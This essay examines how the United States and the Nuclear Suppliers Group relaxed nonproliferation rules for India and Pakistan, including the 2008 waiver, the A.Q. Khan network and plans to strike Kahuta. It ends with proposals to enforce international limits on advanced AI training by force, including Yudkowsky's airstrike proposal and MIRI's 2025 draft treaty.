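India divided its civilian and military facilities by location as well as purpose. It left some facilities off the civilian list because they stood inside larger military sites, even if they did no military work. The power reactors it kept off the list also continued to supply the electricity grid.

The Hyde Act, which Bush signed in December 2006, let the president exempt India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. India first had to meet several conditions, including a credible separation plan and progress on inspections. The two governments agreed on the text of a cooperation agreement in July 2007, but the deal stalled in Delhi. Communist and other left-wing parties, whose votes kept Singh in office, objected that it would draw India into a "strategic alliance" with Washington. They withdrew their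 support in July 2008, and Singh narrowly survived a confidence vote.

The IAEA's Board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August. In the agreement's preamble, India reserved the right to take undefined "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped arriving. Some critics read this as permission to remove reactors from inspection. The agency's director general replied that the agreement's specific rules on termination overrode the preamble. India also accepted an Additional Protocol, but it required only information about nuclear exports, which is much less than most countries agree to provide.

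### The night in Vienna

The suppliers met in August 2008 and failed to agree. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the opposition. They wanted a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology, and an automatic end to trade if it tested again. India demanded an exemption without conditions. On 4 September, as the suppliers met again, a spokesman for India's ruling party said the country was ready to test "not once, not twice but a hundred times" if its interests required.

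American policy strengthened the objectors' case. Two days before the meeting, a congressional committee had published the Bush administration's assurance that its promises of fuel would not protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. According to *Thirty words that saved the day*, Varadarajan's (2008) account from Vienna for The Hindu, Ireland and New Zealand asked why the suppliers should accept weaker terms than the United States had set for itself.

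On 5 September, at Germany's suggestion, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement repeating India's moratorium on nuclear testing and other existing policies. The holdouts then settled for a mention of these commitments. In the *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008), the exemption is "based on" India's commitments, and the group's members must meet if any of them thinks circumstances require it.

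At two in the morning on 6 September, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and China were still undecided. American diplomats lobbied the four governments overnight, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice lobbied by telephone. Bush reportedly called China's president, Hu Jintao, and the Chinese delegation did not attend the final session, according to Pacific Forum (2019). By late morning nobody objected. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* quotes one diplomat who told Reuters that "a lot of us felt pressured".

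The compromise left open what would happen if India tested another nuclear weapon. New Zealand declared that the exemption would become "null and void". But the suppliers would need a consensus to stop trading, so any one of them could block a cutoff. American law would end American trade unless the president intervened. India hoped to stockpile enough fuel to outlast a cutoff. Arms Control Wonk (2008) warned that the suppliers and India had understood the bargain differently and that "one of the two parties is wrong."

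Congress usually has to wait at least 30 days before voting on such an agreement, but it waived the delay. The House approved the deal by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13. The deal took effect on 6 December 2008.

### What each side got

Manmohan Singh said the exemption ended India's "decades-long isolation from the nuclear mainstream". France and Russia soon signed cooperation agreements, and the French company AREVA supplied 300 tonnes of uranium. Canada, whose reactor had made the plutonium for the 1974 test, signed an agreement in 2010 that covered uranium sales. Although the United States had used its influence to open the Indian market, no American company had begun nuclear trade with India by June 2012, partly because a 2010 Indian law could make reactor suppliers pay for accidents.

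Supporters of the deal argue that India was never going to disarm, so it was better to bring part of its program under inspection than none. Rice called the exemption a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework". The eight additional reactors are the best evidence for the supporters' argument, because India could previously have used them to make plutonium for weapons without inspectors knowing. India also promised not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it, though most of its other promises repeated existing policy.

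Critics reply that the deal rewarded a country for staying outside the NPT. Other states had given up nuclear weapons partly in exchange for civilian technology, and India now had both. *US Arm Twisting Wins India a Nuclear Waiver* argues that the exemption in effect added a member to the nuclear club. Bush also gave India the reactor trade that the Carnegie group's 2005 plan would have withheld. Since 2011, however, the suppliers' rules have limited sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to NPT members in good standing, which excludes India. No NPT member has left the treaty to seek similar terms, although the precedent might still do harm later.

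The other main criticism is that importing uranium for the inspected reactors lets India save its own for bombs, even if no imported fuel ever leaves a civilian plant. Before the deal, India had to fuel both its power reactors and its weapons program from limited domestic supplies.

How much this matters depends on which reactors India uses. A reactor run to make plutonium for weapons produces roughly 0.9 grams of it for each megawatt-day of heat. Dhruva, rated at 100 megawatts, would make about 23 kg a year if it ran 70% of the time (100 × 365 × 0.7 × 0.9 grams). At about one tonne of uranium per 1,000 megawatt-days, it would need only about 26 tonnes of fuel, so a uranium shortage was unlikely to stop it. One of the closed power reactors run the same way would need several times as much, so imports could make a real difference there. India does not publish its stocks of weapons material,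 and a larger arsenal would not by itself show that imports were the cause. The deal eased the limit that uranium supply placed on India's plutonium production, but it also restricted that production by putting eight more power reactors under inspection.

### Why the treatment changed

The retaliation view explains little of this history, because India had nuclear weapons both when Washington imposed the 1998 sanctions and when it lifted them. Possession still mattered, because it made disarmament look hopeless. Miller and Scheinman report that Secretary of State Colin Powell said he did not expect India or Pakistan to give up their weapons. The poor prospects for disarmament are a reason to stop punishing a country, but not to sell it reactors.

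The threat view explains why the United States punished India mildly, since India was a democracy that had never threatened it. It cannot explain why US policy changed, because the same was true in 1978, when Congress ended nuclear cooperation, and in 1998, when Clinton imposed sanctions.

American interests had changed since the 1970s, when Nixon favoured Pakistan and was courting China, while India had signed a friendship treaty with Moscow. By 2005 the Soviet Union was gone and many American strategists saw India as a counterweight to China. Bush announced the deal as part of a wider partnership to promote "stability, democracy, prosperity and peace" (Squassoni 2006, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India*). His officials also argued that nuclear power would reduce India's carbon dioxide emissions, so their public case did not rest on China alone. China tried behind the scenes to block the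 exemption, which is consistent with the view that the deal was meant to counterbalance it, but China may also have had other motives, such as its friendship with Pakistan.

The alliance view therefore fits the timing best, but it doesn't by itself explain why Washington offered the deal to India and not to Pakistan, which, unlike India, was a formal American ally in 2005. India had largely kept its nuclear technology to itself, while A. Q. Khan's network had sold Pakistan's to Libya and others. The threat a country was thought to pose still influenced which useful partner got an exemption.

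## Pakistan: waived sanctions and the A.Q. Khan network

The United States set aside its sanctions laws for Pakistan in 1981 and again in 2001, both times because it needed Pakistani help with a war in Afghanistan, though it never offered Pakistan an exemption like India's. Between those wars it cut off aid. Pakistan built a bomb anyway, and A. Q. Khan, the engineer behind its enrichment plant, sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

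### Aid during the Soviet war

President Carter suspended aid to Pakistan in April 1979 after American intelligence discovered that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter offered Pakistan $400 million, which its military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". The Reagan administration raised the offer to $3.2 billion over six years and agreed to sell Pakistan 40 F-16 fighters. Because Pakistan was passing American aid to the Afghan guerrillas, the administration got Congress to waive the Symington Amendment for five years (National Security Archive, 2013). Congress insisted that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a bomb.

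In 1982 Reagan warned Zia that assembling a weapon would end the aid too. That July he sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia in secret. Walters said Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's efforts to buy weapons technology, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Zia denied it.

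According to records collected in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015), by August 1984 senior officials saw a "stark choice" between accepting Pakistan's nuclear work and ending the security relationship. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, wanted Reagan to threaten explicitly to stop aid if Pakistan enriched uranium beyond 5%, a level suitable for power reactors. Reagan wrote to Zia in September that going above 5% would have the same significance as the other forbidden steps, but he did not spell out the threat. Zia replied that Pakistan had no intention of making a bomb, but did not mention the 5% limit. Four months later the administration told Congress that it would supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

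By the standard formula, enriching uranium to the 5% limit takes about 70% of the work needed to reach 90%, so Pakistan could have kept to the limit and still built up a stock that it could quickly enrich for weapons.

### The yearly certificates

From 1985 Pakistan also needed the yearly Pressler certificate that it had no nuclear explosive device. A country could enrich uranium to weapons grade, make every component of a bomb and still pass if it left them unassembled. Reagan certified Pakistan on 27 October 1986, although intelligence reports described rapid recent progress towards a weapon, according to *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, a newspaper article preserved in the CIA's files.

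In July 1987 American agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy beryllium for bombs and high-strength steel for centrifuges. A 1985 law named after Congressman Stephen Solarz required Washington to cut off aid to any country whose government, or its agents, illegally sought such goods in the United States. Adelman wanted Reagan to apply the law, but the State Department objected that this would weaken Reagan in talks with Moscow about Afghanistan. In August Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia that, according to American information, Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90%. Zia laughed off the charge and said that Washington "will have to accept my word".

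A jury convicted Pervez on 17 December. The same day, Reagan certified that Pakistan had no explosive device and told Congress that aid was the most effective way to dissuade it from getting one. Twelve days later, the State Department's intelligence chief wrote that Pakistan's smuggling network could not exist without "government approval, protection, and funding". Reagan applied the Solarz law on 15 January 1988 and waived it in the same decision. A second aid package, worth about $4 billion over six years, went ahead. Reagan certified Pakistan again that November, which allowed $621 million in aid for fiscal year 1990, according to the Heritage Foundation's *What Bush Should Tell Pakistan's Bhutto*.

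The Reagan administration had reason to fear cutting off aid. CIA analysts predicted in 1985 that Zia would respond by helping the Afghan resistance less and working harder on the bomb, and that he might lose power. Reagan could also point out that Pakistan had not tested a weapon. But he did not withhold even the Sidewinder missiles, so he never found out whether withholding aid would have stopped the enrichment.

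### The cutoff of 1990 and the waivers of 2001

Norman Wulf, another arms control official, warned in December 1987 that Washington was unlikely to sustain the relationship after the war in Afghanistan without real nuclear restraint from Pakistan. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush certified Pakistan that year, although officials later admitted knowing that it had probably crossed some of the American red lines. In March 1990, *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(d) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Bush, 1990) waived the Symington sanctions for another year. That October, almost three years after Wulf's warning, Bush declined to sign the Pressler certificate, and most aid and arms sales stopped. Pakistan had ordered 28 more F-16s, which were still undelivered in 1995, according to Senator Larry Pressler (Congressional Record, 1995).

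Critics in Pakistan concluded that the United States had enforced its law as soon as it no longer needed Pakistan. The cutoff came 20 months after Soviet troops left Afghanistan, which suggests that Pakistan's nuclear progress also mattered. But Reagan had certified Pakistan even though he knew it was enriching uranium to weapons grade, so Bush might well have done the same if Soviet troops had still been in Afghanistan.

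It is hard to say when Pakistan first had a usable weapon. *Pakistan's Nuclear Program* argues that it was a covert nuclear power well before 1990, perhaps as early as 1979. The 1979 date is hard to reconcile with the CIA's mid-1984 estimate that Pakistan would need at least two more years to produce enough material for weapons.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons on 28 and 30 May 1998, about two weeks after India, and President Clinton sanctioned both countries. After General Pervez Musharraf seized power in October 1999, Washington also applied a law barring aid to governments installed by a coup, according to PBS. Pakistan was much more vulnerable than India to financial pressure. By 2001 it owed $32 billion abroad, and debt payments took 60% of government revenue, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2001). American aid went mainly to refugees, drug control and education.

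On 22 September 2001, eleven days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush waived the Glenn, Symington and Pressler sanctions. Congress soon let him waive the coup restrictions as well. In 2003 he promised Pakistan $3 billion over five years. Pakistan had not given up any nuclear weapons, but American forces needed its airspace, roads and intelligence to fight in Afghanistan.

The alliance view explains this history better than the other explanations do. Pakistan had no bomb when Washington waived sanctions in 1981 and had one when Bush waived them in 2001, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot account for both decisions. Pakistan also did not become less threatening in the eleven days before the second waiver. The 1998 sanctions are a partial exception, because American law required them after a nuclear test, regardless of what Washington wanted from Pakistan.

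### The plans to bomb Kahuta

India had more to fear from a Pakistani bomb than the United States did, but India discovered the enrichment program late. Its intelligence committee studied Pakistan's nuclear work in 1975 and 1976 and expected any bomb to use plutonium, partly because Indian scientists had found uranium enrichment so difficult. Joshi (2022), in *Hubris, Biases, and Overlearning*, dates the discovery to April 1979, but *Pakistan's Nuclear Program* argues that India knew a good deal throughout the 1970s. Joshi also argues that India could have used force more easily in that decade, when its conventional superiority was unchallenged and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had not yet made Pakistan valuable to Washington.

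Israel's raid on Osirak in June 1981 made an Indian strike on Kahuta seem more feasible. That September, a joint estimate by American intelligence agencies, issued by the CIA (1981), reported that India had contingency plans for a surprise attack late in the year and might use border skirmishes to justify it. The analysts did not doubt that India could carry it out. Kahuta was an easy target because the shock of nearby explosions would probably make the spinning centrifuges destroy themselves. An attack there would release no dangerous radioactive material.

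Pakistan was about to receive F-16s, the aircraft Israel had just used against Iraq, and Indian officials feared that if India attacked Kahuta, Pakistan would use them to bomb Indian nuclear sites. The American aid package therefore helped protect Kahuta from India as well as from American sanctions, but it also gave India a reason to attack before the aircraft arrived. The analysts still expected Prime Minister Indira Gandhi to wait, partly because an attack might provoke an oil embargo by Muslim countries or draw in China.

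Pakistan Today's *India, Israel almost attacked Kahuta* collects later accounts of what India considered:

| Date | Reported plan | Reported reason it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| June 1981 | Air force study finds that India could destroy Kahuta | Fear of full-scale war |
| March 1982 | Military advisers propose an attack | Gandhi rejects it |
| 1983 | Gandhi asks the air force for a new plan | Pakistan threatens India's nuclear center at Trombay |
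| 1984 | India plans a strike, possibly with Israel | Pakistan learns of the danger and strengthens its air defences |

These accounts rely heavily on journalists and Indian defence analysts, and they conflict. The researcher W. P. S. Sidhu first revealed the 1981 study in 1996, according to Brookings' *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta*. The Israeli role is less certain. The journalists Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark say Gandhi approved an Israeli-led raid in March 1984 and then backed off under American pressure, but the Indian strategist Bharat Karnad says she vetoed it. Richard Barlow, a former CIA officer, also says she refused, according to Business Today's *Ex-CIA officer confirms Indira Gandhi blocked India-Israel strike on Pak nuke site* (2025).

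The Pakistani threat against Trombay is better supported. Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, reportedly delivered it to the Indian nuclear scientist Raja Ramanna at a meeting in Vienna. Dawn reports that Anwar Shamim, Pakistan's air force chief at the time, also wrote in his memoir that Pakistan had warned India.

Trombay had research reactors and lay on the edge of Bombay, a city of more than eight million people. In 1981, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California found that if bombs breached Pakistan's own power reactor at Karachi, the escaping radioactive iodine could cause "heavy casualties" from thyroid cancer, according to the National Security Archive (2025). The Trombay reactors were smaller, but even without a nuclear weapon, Pakistan could have answered an attack that released almost no radiation with one that endangered Bombay.

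American warnings made an Indian attack less likely to succeed because they took away the advantage of surprise. On 16 September 1984 the US ambassador, Deane Hinton, told Zia that the United States would notify him at once if it saw signs that India was preparing to attack. Six days later a foreign official, whom some accounts identify as the CIA's deputy director, told Pakistan that an air strike was possible.

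These changes could reverse the enforcer's decision in the earlier example, which used invented numbers. With a 60% chance of success, the enforcer expected to gain 60 units and lose 20. If the loss of surprise cuts that chance to 40%, the expected gain falls to 40. If new aircraft raise the chance of retaliation from 20% to 50%, and a reactor in the target area doubles the damage to 100 units, the total expected loss rises to 60 (0.5 × 100 + 10). The enforcer should then hold back, even though its target has no bomb.

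India's restraint therefore supports the broad version of the retaliation view. It also shows that an ally can help a state survive its exposed period by arming and warning it. India had another reason to hesitate, since it was considering nuclear weapons of its own and could hope to deter a nuclear-armed Pakistan instead of destroying its program.

In December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992, most recently in 2026, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). Each government has to trust the other's list, but the agreement has survived every crisis since.

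### What Khan sold

Khan learned about centrifuges in the 1970s while working in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took designs and suppliers' names back to Pakistan. Dutch authorities twice held off arresting him because American intelligence officials wanted to keep watching him, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005). Pakistan began buying parts from Urenco's suppliers in 1975, and Khan later used the same kind of buying network to supply other countries.

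Iran, the first known customer, obtained centrifuge designs and parts in 1987 and more in the 1990s. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, according to Musharraf. The Congressional Research Service (2002) notes that Pakistan had acquired medium-range missiles from North Korea. Many analysts suspect that Pakistan paid for them partly with enrichment technology, which its government denies. Libya placed the largest order, for a complete enrichment plant, and also received a warhead design. Some of the documents Libya received came wrapped in plastic bags from an Islamabad dry cleaner, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*.

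In October 2003 Italian authorities seized the *BBC China*, a German ship carrying parts for about 1,000 centrifuges from Malaysia to Libya. Two days later US Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage went to Islamabad and demanded that Musharraf shut the network down. "If I ever perspired, it was then," Musharraf later said, according to Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*. When Libya gave up its program that December, its records exposed much of the rest of the network.

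Musharraf said that Washington had shown him no evidence before that October, though he had heard suspicions about Khan since February 2000. The State Department replied that the two governments had discussed the problem for much longer, and it praised Pakistan for taking the matter seriously, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*.

### A confession, a pardon and an alliance

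On 4 February 2004 Khan apologized on national television. He took full responsibility and said the government had never authorized his sales. The Independent's *The mysterious world of Pakistan's Dr Strangelove* reports that Musharraf pardoned him within a day, called him "our national hero", and said, "I have tried to shield him". Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* says that Khan had to help Pakistani investigators in return for the pardon. He remained under house arrest until a Pakistani court freed him in 2009.

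Pakistan refused to let American or IAEA investigators question Khan, who died in 2021. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistan's disturbing nuclear trail* explains that they wanted to know whether he had offered his plans to countries besides Libya, North Korea and Iran. Musharraf offered to discuss the findings of Pakistan's own inquiry but rejected international supervision of the country's nuclear program, according to Newsline (2004).

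Pakistan's leaders may also have wanted to protect themselves. People close to Khan told Time that Musharraf feared Khan would implicate senior officers, and one said that "everyone got a cut". In a private letter of December 2003, published as *A letter written by A.Q. Khan to his wife*, Khan described sending 135 planeloads of equipment on C-130 military transports to build a centrifuge plant in China, which he could hardly have done without official help. That does not prove that anyone approved the later sales to Libya, and Khan had an interest in spreading the blame.

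Six weeks after the pardon, Secretary of State Colin Powell announced in Islamabad that the United States would make Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally". Bush signed the designation in June 2004. It gave Pakistan easier access to American weapons and military research but did not commit the United States to defend it. The next year Washington agreed to sell Pakistan F-16s again.

### Whether leniency was worth it

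Supporters of this policy thought the United States needed Musharraf. His government was arresting members of al-Qaeda, and he had survived two assassination attempts in December 2003. If he had handed Khan, a national hero, to foreign investigators, he might have lost power, and nobody could be sure who would then control Pakistan's weapons. His cooperation also helped close the network, and in September 2004 Pakistan passed a stricter law on nuclear exports.

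Critics replied that the arrangement let the most damaging known nuclear smuggler escape trial and left investigators unable to establish who else had been involved. ElBaradei said that Khan "was not working alone". Another state that sold enrichment plants could also expect to escape penalty as long as Washington needed its help.

The dates of Khan's sales do not clearly support either side. Iran first bought from him in 1987, when American aid to Pakistan was near its peak, but the North Korean and Libyan deals came mostly in the 1990s, when Pakistan was under sanctions. The stronger criticism is that in the 1980s American officials knew Pakistan's government was protecting its smugglers and could have pressed harder to break up the network before it began selling abroad. The centrifuges that Israel and the United States bombed in Iran in 2025 included machines descended from Khan's designs.

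### Pakistan in 2025 and 2026

Pakistan had an estimated 170 warheads in 2025, but they did not prevent an Indian attack. After gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck what it called terrorist infrastructure at nine sites in May. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* reports Pakistan's claim that it shot down five Indian aircraft. On the night of 9 May, explosions hit the Nur Khan air base, a few kilometres from the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The Express Tribune reports that some people read this as a signal that India could attack the nuclear command. A ceasefire followed on 10 May.

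India attacked Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, but was not trying to disarm it, so the fighting does not refute the narrow version of the retaliation view. It does show that nuclear weapons protect a state less well against limited strikes than against an attempt to destroy its arsenal. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, describe American mediation in five crises between the two countries and warn against relying on it to end the next one.

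On 18 June 2025 Trump hosted Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, for lunch at the White House. Four days later American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment plants. During the 2026 war with Iran, which was fought partly over Iran's nuclear program, the United States relied on Pakistan, the source of Iran's centrifuge technology, to mediate. Pakistan hosted the talks between Washington and Tehran that failed in Islamabad in April.

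Washington still has some objections to Pakistan's weapons, and in December 2024 it sanctioned the state agency that develops the country's long-range missiles. But the penalties target particular organizations and missile suppliers, and Washington no longer conditions its relationship with Pakistan on limits to the arsenal.

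## Proposals to enforce limits on AI by force

Some people who want governments to halt advanced AI cite the attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran as precedents. They fear that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, could escape control and kill everyone no matter which country built it. They therefore think a ban that some countries could ignore would protect nobody. They usually want to control compute, because training the most advanced AI takes thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies can make, and chips are easier to track than ideas.

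### Yudkowsky's airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known early proposal in a TIME essay of March 2023. He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, the computing work that creates an AI model. He wrote that allied governments should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike, even in a country that had not signed the ban, and should say openly that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop such training.

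Yudkowsky wrote in a later comment that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first should stand, after some readers thought he wanted nuclear strikes. But he said conventional strikes should go ahead even if the target was a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. His example was a Russian data center that Britain, the United States and China believed could kill everyone. He wanted the three countries to announce their intentions well in advance, because a Russian government that expected them to back down might build the data center and start a war by mistake. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

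In the earlier invented example, a strike on a nuclear-armed state had a 60% chance of success, a direct loss of 10 units and a possible loss of 2,000 from retaliation. If retaliation were certain, the enforcer should attack only if success was worth more than 3,350 units ((2,000 + 10) / 0.6). Delaying a bomb would hardly be worth that much, but saving a country's population might be. The proposal therefore depends on whether governments share Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger.

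Yudkowsky acknowledged that most agreements, including the nuclear ones, bind only the countries that sign them. He cited Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak as a precedent for striking a country outside an agreement, and thought that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. But Iraq had signed the NPT, so the raid is a poor example of force against a non-signatory. The raid also led Iraq to start a much larger secret nuclear program.

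### The limits in the 2025 draft

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI proposed a halt in a draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They call their numbers best guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

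The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Amount of training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | One week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

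For further training of models that already exist, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP.

Article V would give members 120 days to move large computing clusters into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them. The rule would cover every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own enough to break the rule by accident.

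Inspectors would struggle to enforce such a low threshold. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data center with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. Based on the calculations behind the table, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the banned level in about 12 days. Reaching that level would not by itself produce a dangerous AI, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. The draft sets the limit low to leave a margin of safety.

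The margin would shrink as training methods improved. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for four years, the requirement would fall 81-fold, and 16 chips could do in nine days what had taken them two years. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

Under Article VI, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries that refused to join. Under Article I, only members could own chips that could lead to ASI if left unsupervised. Non-members could still rent computing power in a member country, under monitoring. Scher and colleagues compare this arrangement to IAEA safeguards.

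The draft is stricter than the NPT towards countries that never join or that leave. India, Israel and Pakistan avoided the NPT's ban by not joining, but the draft would give no country that option. A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, rather than the NPT's three, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build ASI. These terms address Cirincione's complaint that the NPT is easy to leave. Someone would still have to enforce them, however, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT.

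### Who could attack whom

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members and could admit others. Decisions the draft calls "proactive" would need consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that coordinates inspections. The Council could also amend the treaty without a vote of the other members.

Scher and colleagues write that the Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". That board belongs to the IAEA, and no member of it has a veto. A council of two governments with vetoes is closer to the UN Security Council.

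Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of a violation must notify it, and the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can go to the Council, which can order more monitoring, make the accused give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. No rule requires a Council member to recuse itself when it is accused, so on the most natural reading the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

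Article XII, on "Protective Actions", lets any member use force without asking the Council if there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is developing ASI or is about to. The permitted measures include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The article names no one to judge the evidence beforehand, so the decision is left to the attacker. The attacker would not have to prove that the target intended to build ASI, because Article II presumes that aim behind any unauthorized work that breaks the training limits.

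| Step | Who decides | Could the United States or China block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a suspected site | Executive Council | Yes, even at its own sites |
| Finding a violation or calling for sanctions | Executive Council | Yes, even when it is the accused |
| Attacking a suspected ASI project | Any member, alone | No |
| Ruling that an attack was unjustified | Executive Council | Yes, even when it was the attacker |

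On paper, any member could bomb an American or Chinese data center, and the target would have promised in advance not to treat a "measured" attack as a provocation or to retaliate. In practice, each government would decide for itself whether an attack on its territory had been measured, so a small country would be reckless to rely on the promise. The United States and China are the members most able to use Article XII against each other, so whether enforcement would be selective depends on military power as well as the text.

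Article XII limits what an attacker may do. The attacker should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly identify its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not seek territory or regime change. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on it could veto an unfavourable ruling.

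The legal basis for using force against non-members is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Article 51 refers to cases where an armed attack occurs, and training an AI model is not obviously an armed attack. Members could promise not to complain about attacks on one another, but they could not waive the rights of a country that had never joined.

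### The precedents behind Article XII

The precedents Scher and colleagues list for Protective Actions are the UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. They caution that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it will work.

In both Iraq and Iran, inspectors lost access after the bombing. This is a serious problem for the draft, which relies on inspectors to watch declared chips and confirm that a threat has ended. A country that expected a second strike would have good reason to scatter its surviving chips and hide them.

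The ban on regime change may also be hard to keep. The war with Iran that began three months after the draft appeared was partly about the country's nuclear program, but President Trump also urged Iranians to take over their government.

### Strikes on China as American policy

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, raises the possibility of strikes without any treaty in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper considers how the United States might stop China from being the first to get artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match humans at a wide variety of tasks. MIRI's draft would stop both countries, whereas under this policy the United States could continue its own work.

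The report's nine recommendations do not include a strike. They do include an exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene" against Chinese AGI, and preparations to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China succeeds first. Stokes discusses bombing as an option for whichever country has fallen behind. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report's observation that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions" and its suggestion that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, the report also warns that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

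Stokes went further at an online event on 3 September. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify espionage or strikes on Chinese data centers, according to a South China Morning Post article quoted in *Quick Luddite Notes*. The Star ran the story as *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), which sounds more like a call for war than for planning.

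Stokes compared the preparation he wants to how earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons. A closer parallel is the American planning in 1963 and 1964 for attacks on China's nuclear plants. Robert Johnson argued then that the danger was tolerable and that an attack would not delay it for long. Some of Stokes's findings also weaken the case for attacking, since CNAS says that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant and that nobody may be able to observe when it arrives. An attacker could therefore strike too early, or find it was already too late.

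China could now answer an attack with far more force than it could in 1964. Hu Xijin, the former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, responded that China would retaliate with missiles against the American mainland, not just in the Asia-Pacific, according to SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Hu does not speak for the government, but China has the weapons to carry out his threat.

In a wartime attack on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Iran was retaliating against the United States, not enforcing a limit on AI, but the attack shows that data centers are vulnerable to ordinary weapons.

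Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect attacks of this kind between great powers whether or not anyone signs a treaty. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they argue that countries will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, and will stop the rival with cyberattacks or strikes on its data centers and power supplies. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Their model is deterrence between armed rivals, whereas Yudkowsky and the MIRI team draw on strikes against countries that had no bomb.

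### Inspections and supply controls without strikes

Other proposals would build the limits into the chips. Supervisors could then check remotely what a data center was doing, without moving its hardware to a special site. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that mechanisms able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be ready within months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress.

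*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "pause button" that would combine limits built into chips with export controls, licences and tracking of chip sales.

Scher and colleagues describe several similar devices that governments could add to their own agreement:

- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.
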